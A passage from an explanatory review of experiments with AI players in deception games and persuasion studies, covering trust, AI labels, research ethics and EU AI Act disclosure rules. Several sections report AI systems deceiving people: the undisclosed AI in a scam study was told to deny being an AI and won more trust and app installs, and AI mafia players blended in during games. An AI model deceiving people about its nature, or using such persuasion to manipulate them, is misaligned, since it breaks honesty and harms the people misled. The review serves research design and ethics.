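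Games with no AI provide the cleanest measure of how often players mistake humans for AI, provided that players receive the same information and answer the same questions as in the mixed games. Yan and colleagues included such all-human groups. However, suspicion of humans may be higher in games that do contain an AI, because one exposed machine can make players doubt everyone else, as happened in Flamino and colleagues' debates. Organisers therefore need two human baselines, one from all-human games and one from people who played alongside the AI. The difference between the two would show how much the AI's presence increases suspicion of humans, although it would also include the effect of having a stronger or weaker opponent.

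## Labels, trust and persuasion in conversation

*Persuasion by argument* gives listeners reasons they can judge for themselves, while *persuasion by trust* depends on their belief that the speaker is honest, means well or will keep a promise. In Diplomacy, for example, if England is told that a Russian fleet in the Barents Sea can reach Norway this turn, England can check the map, whoever made the claim. But if Germany promises to support England's army in Norway, England has to trust Germany. Since an AI label is information only about the speaker, it should weaken promises more than arguments.

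None of the Diplomacy, Avalon or Werewolf studies randomly assigned labels to its AI players. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read messages or chatted outside a game of deception.

### Arguments about policy

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by the language model GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The increase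 was almost the same with the AI label as with no label.

Of the participants who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the two labels runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8, and a 2.9-point loss would be about 30% of the average shift. The study therefore rules out a large penalty for AI authorship but not a modest one.

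People may think less of an AI author and still take its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which telling people that the author was an AI made it seem less competent but did not change their willingness to use or share the advice. Ratings of a speaker are therefore a poor way to measure how listeners act on what they hear.

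In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label along with the bot's instructions, which told it to persuade with facts and to conceal that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

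The label's effect was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Because almost everyone believed this even without a label, the experiment can't show how people respond when they discover that a supposed human is a machine. It is better evidence about products that people already recognise as AI.

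The amount of information in AI arguments may explain why they still persuade people when labeled as AI-written. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not tell people whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. The AI models moved opinions on British policies 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants rated this slower AI as more humanlike, but that did not offset the effect of giving less information.

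Organisers who shorten and delay an agent's messages to hide that it is an AI may lower its score more than they would by labelling it as one, at least where persuasion depends on facts.

### Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs

*Human* and *AI* labels made a clear difference in one of two similar experiments on conspiracy beliefs. The label had no significant effect in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, but there the alternative to "AI" was "expert", a word that only implies a human. In comments at the end, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The experiment may therefore have compared a known AI with a partner many people were unsure about.

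Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a more explicit deception. They recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Participants in the human-label group read that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points, compared with seven in the AI-label group. They also rated their partner as more neutral, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made the partner seem more neutral.

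The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving 182 in the human-label group. Excluding people based on answers they gave after treatment may have removed those who were hardest to persuade. If the 87 had lost seven points of confidence, like people who saw the AI label, including them would reduce the human label's lead from about six points to four. If their beliefs had not changed, the lead would be under two points. The label may still matter for personal subjects such as health, but the six-point estimate is probably too high.

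### Closeness after fifteen minutes

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two double-blind trials with 492 students in total. In an exercise designed to help strangers get acquainted quickly, each participant spent about 15 minutes answering questions and reading a partner's answers to them. Participants thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected all the answers beforehand, some from six students and some from a language model writing as six invented students. A virtual waiting room and random delays supported the deception.

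In the first trial, all 322 participants read that their partner was human. Half answered small-talk questions and half answered personal ones, such as one about their most treasured memory. They then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, from separate to almost fully overlapping. After personal questions, AI partners received an average rating of 4.48 and human partners 3.85, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.028). After small talk, human partners were rated higher (4.33 to 3.82), but not significantly.

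The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more such words. Unlike the invented students, the real ones had something to lose by revealing themselves, because they were writing to a stranger in the same room. Their caution may have lowered the human score.

The second trial used only the personal questions and varied the label. It combined 164 participants from the first trial with 170 new ones who read that their partner was an AI. The table gives average closeness, with the figures for the AI label estimated from the published averages and approximate group sizes.

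| Who wrote the answers | Label says human | Label says AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

Across both kinds of author, closeness averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.028). After adjusting for the other factors, the label accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation between people. Closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange among participants who thought their partner was an AI.

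The article's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The table fits this, since the AI's lead almost disappears under the AI label. But the direct test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so the data are also compatible with the label reducing closeness equally for human and AI authors. There is stronger evidence that an AI label reduces closeness in general.

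People also wrote less to a supposed AI, averaging 182 words instead of 198. The partner's answers were fixed, so this could not affect them. In a live game, however, an AI that receives shorter messages has less information about the other player's plans and fewer chances to build an alliance, so a label could have further effects that this design excludes.

The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a money game, but nearly half the participants sent the maximum amount, so the amounts varied too little to analyse. The trials show that a label can make people feel less close to a partner, but they don't show whether it makes people trust that partner less with something valuable.

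### A week with an undisclosed AI

Trust had more time to develop in a seven-day scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners, a human and an undisclosed AI. The AI was instructed to deny being an AI if asked. Participants installed an app more than twice as often when the AI requested it as when the human did, and they reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.076).

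Participants sent the AI roughly 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as attentive and caring, while the human partners took part as one of their regular work duties. Some of the extra trust in the AI may reflect how much more participants talked with it. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so part of the difference in compliance may be due to the apps themselves.

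Some participants briefly doubted that the AI was human, but none saw a label, so the study does not show how much trust or compliance would have survived one. Kleinert and colleagues' quarter of a standard deviation can't simply be subtracted from the study's results, because a label on the first day might discourage long conversations and so prevent much of the trust from forming. Someone who first saw the label on the seventh day, after coming to enjoy the conversations, might care less about it or might feel betrayed.

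### Relying on a promise

A player can rely on a promise without feeling close to whoever made it. In Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, students knew they were playing against GPT-5.2. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and 84% when they could chat before each game. The two groups came from different universities, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. When students could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than other students did with a human. In two-player games without chat, including those of Dvorak and colleagues, people had cooperated less with machines than with humans.

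The rules made promises to cooperate fairly safe to believe. Both players earned 30 points in a round if they cooperated and 17 if they both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. If betrayal leads to mutual defection for the rest of the game, the expected totals are

- always cooperating: 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150
- betraying in the first round: 37 + (0.8 × 17) ÷ 0.2 = 105

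A selfish partner that expected this punishment would keep its promise unless the chance of another round fell below 35%. In Diplomacy, an attack can leave the victim too weak to retaliate effectively, and a promise may become worthless long before the game ends.

Whether a small loss of trust changes a player's decision depends on the stakes. Suppose a kept promise gains the player G, a broken one costs L, and refusing the deal changes nothing. If p is the player's estimate of the chance that the other side will keep its word, accepting is worthwhile when

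p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the player should accept whenever p is above 50%, so a label that lowers p from 80% to 70% doesn't change the decision. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%, and the same label means the player should refuse instead of accept. Whether a modest effect on a trust rating changes a decision could therefore depend on the stakes of the deal.

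### Argument and trust in the two games

Diplomacy scores depend heavily on promises of support. Even advice that a player can check on the map may require trust. For example, moving a fleet north could be a good response to Russia but leave London open to the player who suggested it. Closeness may also help players persuade each other, since the same pairs negotiate privately for many turns.

In Avalon, how much a player needs the others' trust depends on the team. A Good player can argue from the public record of votes and failed quests, and the others can check the reasoning without trusting the speaker. An Evil player can use the same record selectively, but must also persuade others that a saboteur is safe to take on a quest. Labeling a player as an AI should therefore reduce its wins more on the Evil team, where wins also come closer to measuring manipulation. Closeness between players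 probably matters less, because discussion is public and a game is short.

Games also leave less room for the kind of argument that seems to make AI persuasive about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could draw on facts about the world, many of them new to the listener, while an Avalon game produces a few votes and party lists that everyone has already seen. Null results for labels on policy arguments may therefore underestimate how much a label would affect a game score.

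### When the speaker is an opponent

People in the policy experiments had no obvious reason to see the AI as an adversary. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of giving people such a reason in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans chat with ChatGPT about an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the opposing political party. The strongest version, which also linked the head of OpenAI to that party, made the chat 28% less effective at correcting the misconception (95% interval 16% to 40%). Participants who saw this version also wrote more and argued back more than those who saw no warning.

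Participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT whether or not they saw the warning, so the warning changed whose side they thought it was on. An AI label in Diplomacy could have a similar effect if players see the machine as a common enemy, as some players who hunted Meta's earlier agent may have done. They might then look for flaws in its proposals that they would have overlooked in a human's.

Opposed interests could also make a label matter less. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing the bot's instructions halved persuasion, but many people there might not otherwise have thought about the bot's purpose. In Avalon, everyone knows from the start that some players must lie, so players may already doubt every speaker and have less trust for a label to reduce.

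Competition between speakers can make a label matter more. Participants in the policy chats heard from only one side, while a Diplomacy player may receive rival offers from two neighbours and be able to accept only one. Suppose the player thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI will keep its word and a 65% chance that a human will. If the offers are otherwise equal, a label that lowers the AI's figure by ten points, to 60%, would lead the player to choose the human, even though the player still thinks the AI would probably keep its promise.

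To test whether a label mainly makes players distrust the AI's promises or dismiss its arguments, organisers could label the AI in a random half of their games and classify its suggestions. Some Diplomacy moves depend on the AI keeping a promise, while others succeed without its help and don't expose the player to attack from it. If the label makes players less likely to follow only the suggestions that depend on a promise, distrust is the likely cause. If it reduces how often they follow both kinds by about the same amount, they are probably rejecting the arguments because an AI made them.

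## Consent, deception and the duty to disclose

People who play Mafia accept that the other players will lie to them, but they have not agreed to be lied to by the organisers, whom they rely on to explain the rules. Organisers who want to measure how people respond to an unannounced AI therefore have to decide how much they may withhold, and whether their design also requires players to believe something false.

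### Withholding, implying and lying

Organisers can say nothing about AI, post a general notice that few players will connect with their own game, lead players to a false conclusion without saying anything false, or tell them something false. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, illustrates the difference between the last two with a 58-year-old man who tells a stranger his age. He lies if he says he is closer to 40 than to 50, but he can also mislead the stranger truthfully by saying he is closer to 50 than to 40, since the stranger will probably picture a man in his late forties. Gneezy counts both as deception because each gives the stranger a belief the man knows is false.

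The designs in earlier sections fall on different sides of this line:

| What the organisers did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Said nothing about AI | The student debates of Flamino and colleagues; the first trust experiment of Jiang and colleagues |
| Posted a general notice | Cicero's league on webDiplomacy |
| Implied something false | The Avalon games of Rahimirad and colleagues, with six people in the room to match six players on the screen; the communication game with GPT-5, with its staged wait for a free partner |
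| Stated something false | The mislabelled partners of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues; the people labelled AI by Godazgar and colleagues; the week of chats run by Gressel and colleagues |
| Told players the truth, though not always all of it | The Diplomacy games of Wongkamjan and colleagues; the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues; Ferraz and Houf's auction |

Not disclosing an AI opponent misleads fewer people in games where players already expect bots. Staying silent is also hard in a game with chat, because a player can ask an opponent whether it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues instructed their AI to deny it. Organisers who give such an instruction are making a false statement through the agent, even if their own briefing is entirely true. The denial is less objectionable when players have been warned that one of them is a machine meant to stay hidden, because it is then a move in the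 game, like a werewolf's claim to be a villager. Xu and colleagues' consent form also warned players that the AI might lie.

### Why economists object

Experimental economists have a strong norm against deceiving participants. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, surveyed the field and found a consensus against giving false information, but disagreement about omitting information or misleading without lying. The journal *Experimental Economics* enforces the norm by not considering papers that use deception.

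The objection to deception is partly moral. Vernon Smith, who did much to establish the norm, later wrote, "My real reason was that it is immoral." The objection is also practical, because participants who doubt their instructions are no longer playing the game the researcher described. Gneezy's example is the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to an anonymous stranger. Someone who suspects that the stranger doesn't exist has no reason to be generous, so the gift no longer measures generosity.

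Gneezy considers the harm to other researchers the strongest argument. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, tested for this harm by deceiving some participants in one study, telling them so, and inviting them to another. Significantly fewer of the deceived participants came back, and many who did played differently. There is less evidence that suspicion spreads to people who have not been deceived. Gneezy quotes a 2002 review by Ortmann and Hertwig, who found that being deceived makes people suspicious and probably changes many of their decisions, but found little sign of wider damage to researchers' reputations.

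Recruitment websites make the problem harder to contain, because the same people take part in studies from many fields. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes how often researchers on human–AI interaction deceive participants, for example by presenting hand-written answers as AI output. He asks what happens to people who spend their days on such studies and repeatedly learn at the end that they were misled. One possible result is that they stop believing researchers even when they tell the truth. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, which involved no deception, most participants who read that they would face a human ended up disbelieving it. Past deception may have contributed, as may the spread of real bots, but nobody has separated their effects.

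If the norm against deception exists to prevent lost trust, it is odd to ban only false statements, because misleading people without lying can damage their trust too. Hersch (2015) makes this criticism in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*. A student who learns that the software only pretended to search for a free partner is unlikely to be reassured that the instructions contained no false statements.

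Gneezy draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the state of online research. He would keep the strict ban on deception in physical laboratories. Online, where the rules are already looser, he would forbid outright lies but allow some other deception when the benefits justify it. This would permit a staged wait but not a false label. The weakness of this proposal is that the permitted deception could erode the trust that honest designs need. An organiser who truthfully announces a one-in-six chance of facing an AI, for example, needs players to believe it. Gneezy makes an exception for games about generosity and fairness, which he thinks belong in the strictly run laboratories. These include many of the bargaining and trust games that researchers now run with AI.

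### Why psychologists allow it

The American Psychological Association, whose rules Gneezy quotes, allows psychologists to deceive participants only where "effective non-deceptive alternative procedures are not feasible". Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. The Personal Imitation Game roughly followed this model, with ethics approval for hiding the AI and a debriefing at the end.

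The argument for deception is that some questions can't be answered without it. For example, organisers can directly measure how a machine does when players are told it is a person only by giving it a false label. But many organisers don't need that result. If they want to know whether people treat an AI worse when it is labelled as one, they can compare labelled with unlabelled machines, and a false label is then hard to justify under the psychologists' rule.

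Debriefing corrects what participants believe about the study they have just finished, but it also leads them to doubt the next one. In a league it conflicts with blinding, which is why Meta told Cicero's opponents about the AI only after the whole experiment was over. The right to withdraw data can also bias a manipulation score. If the players the AI fooled most are also the most offended, they may be the first to remove their games, and the AI will look less persuasive than it was.

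### What European law requires

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. An organisation that builds a game agent for its own use can therefore be a provider. An organisation outside the EU can also be one if people in the EU receive the system's output.

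This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force a few days earlier, postponed several other deadlines in the Act but left this one in place, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The only grace period under Article 50, which ended on 2 December 2026, covered a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

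Providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. One example is a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, where no other person could be taking part. The case is very different when an AI takes a seat that a person could equally well occupy, and the Commission adds that people who know AI agents exist do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it.

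The guidelines also rule out two ways organisers have avoided identifying an AI player. A general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough, and a system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks. By this standard, webDiplomacy's notice would probably not be enough for an ordinary commercial service today, although Cicero's league took place before the Act came into force.

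The Act exempts much academic work because it does not cover systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives an example close to a Turing test, in which researchers build a speaking AI to find out whether people can tell it from a human. They do not have to disclose that it is an AI, but data protection law and ethical standards for research still apply. The exemption ends once someone uses the system for another purpose.

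Several cases that matter for tournaments remain unsettled:

- **Commercial models.** Many game agents consist of a few instructions and a company's general-purpose model. Recital 25 of the Act, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, keeps any AI system that was not made solely for research within the law, even when researchers use it. Article 50 applies to systems rather than to the models underneath them, so an agent written for one experiment may still qualify for the exemption. The Commission's example does not address this.
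- **Mixed purposes.** A company may run a tournament partly for science and partly for publicity, which makes "solely" difficult to claim. A separate exclusion covers testing before a product's release, but it does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a public game server could well count as such.
- **Warnings without labels.** A player who reads that one of six opponents is an AI, and then negotiates with all six, knows that one of those conversations is with a machine. Whether this satisfies Article 50 is unclear. The Commission wants disclosures to be specific to the interaction, which counts against it.

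Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Stating the odds

Organisers can keep players uncertain without deceiving them by announcing the true chance that an opponent is a machine, as Ferraz and Houf did in some of their sessions. Gneezy describes a related method from an earlier coordination game experiment, in which Eckel and Wilson (2007) told participants that some opponents were real players and others simulated. Participants played against both but earned money only from games against the real ones.

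A lower chance of facing an AI means that organisers need more encounters, but a higher chance makes players quick to suspect everyone. To observe 100 encounters with an AI, organisers need 200 encounters in total if the chance is one in two, but 1,000 if it is one in ten. Suppose that a player receives a long, polished message of a kind that the AI sends three times as often as people do. If the announced chance of an AI was one in ten, the odds of facing one rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If it was one in two, they rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. People sometimes write such messages too, so a high announced chance also leads players to suspect humans, which lowers the human scores that organisers want to compare with the AI's.

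### Volunteers who agree to be surprised

Organizers can also make a player unlikely to face an AI in any one game by spreading the AI's games over a long period, among people who have agreed to play it. Google's AI company DeepMind did this in 2019 with AlphaStar, its agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. The game's publisher announced the plan on 10 July, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

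Blizzard Entertainment's original notice, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, announced that AlphaStar would play a small number of one-on-one matches on the European ranked ladder. Players opted in by clicking a button in the game and could opt out at any time. Normal matchmaking might then pair them with AlphaStar, and the result affected their ranking like any other. Blizzard said in the notice that it would not reveal when or how often AlphaStar played. DeepMind wanted to see how the agent did against people using their usual mix of strategies. Meta later had a similar reason for hiding Cicero, but unlike Cicero's opponents, AlphaStar's had accepted the secrecy beforehand, as patients in a drug trial do.

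Volunteers differ from typical players. They may be unusually curious about AI or keen to beat it, and they may look for it in every match during the trial. The fair human benchmark is therefore volunteers' results against other volunteers, not the average player's results on the ladder.

Consent is also harder to arrange in a game with more players. AlphaStar needed one willing opponent at a time, while an AI in Diplomacy needs six. If 60% of a league's members opted in, only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of randomly chosen groups of six would be all volunteers. Organisers would have to seat the volunteers together, which a small league may not be able to do. StarCraft matches also depend on what players do with their armies, whereas an AI that negotiates gives its opponents far more text to examine. Volunteers for a game with negotiation should know that the AI may lie to them.

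### True labels in some of the games

Organisers can measure what a label adds to a warning by warning everyone that some opponents are machines, then truthfully labelling all opponents in a random subset of games, as Jiang and colleagues did in their later trust experiments. Players need to know that some games have no labels. Otherwise they may take a missing label to mean "human", and the organisers would have misled them by implication.

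This design can't show how the AI would do if players were certain it was human. It can also require many games. Suppose warned players recognise the invented agents X and Y as often as in the earlier example. X then persuades 27% of them without a label and 15% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, organisers need about 180 labelled and 180 unlabelled encounters. Most players recognise Y even without a label, so its rate falls only from 18% to 15%, and detecting that drop takes about 2,400 encounters of each kind. These figures are for independent encounters, so organisers would need more for games in which players talk to one another.

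### Keeping people and machines apart

Researchers don't have to hide or disclose an AI opponent if people and AIs play in separate games. *Hidden in Plain Text*, for example, compares 35 Mafia games among copies of the language model GPT-4o with 28 earlier games among people. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, predicted the two mafia members in each game from transcripts with the players' roles removed.

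| | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per game | 269 | 73 |
| Words per message | 110 | 6 |
| Detector named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Detector named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |

There are too few data to support the researchers' conclusion that language models are better than people at this kind of deception. The detector read each game up to the end of the first day, then the second and so on, so the percentages are based on 111 readings of 35 games and 87 readings of 28. Even if the readings were independent, the six-point gap in the third row would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Allowing for the different rates of random guessing reduces the gap to less than four points. By the fourth day, the detector had caught at least one mafia member in seven of nine AI games but only five of eight human ones,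 although the researchers describe the result as consistent from day to day.

The AI transcripts were also far longer, at roughly 30,000 words per game against 430. The researchers doubted that this had overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each new day also adds votes and eliminations, which are useful clues, so accuracy could have risen even if the length of the messages was reducing it.

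The main limitation is that no person played against an AI in these games, and more games of the same kind would not fix this. An AI mafia member had to blend in with other copies of the same model, which may be much easier than blending in with people who write six words at a time. The judge was also a language model, and it may not read human text as well as machine-written text, or the reverse. The comparison therefore can't be used to estimate how often the AI would fool people, how often they would recognise it, or whether they would trust it less if they did. The method is better suited to comparing AI models with one another, provided that they write at similar length.
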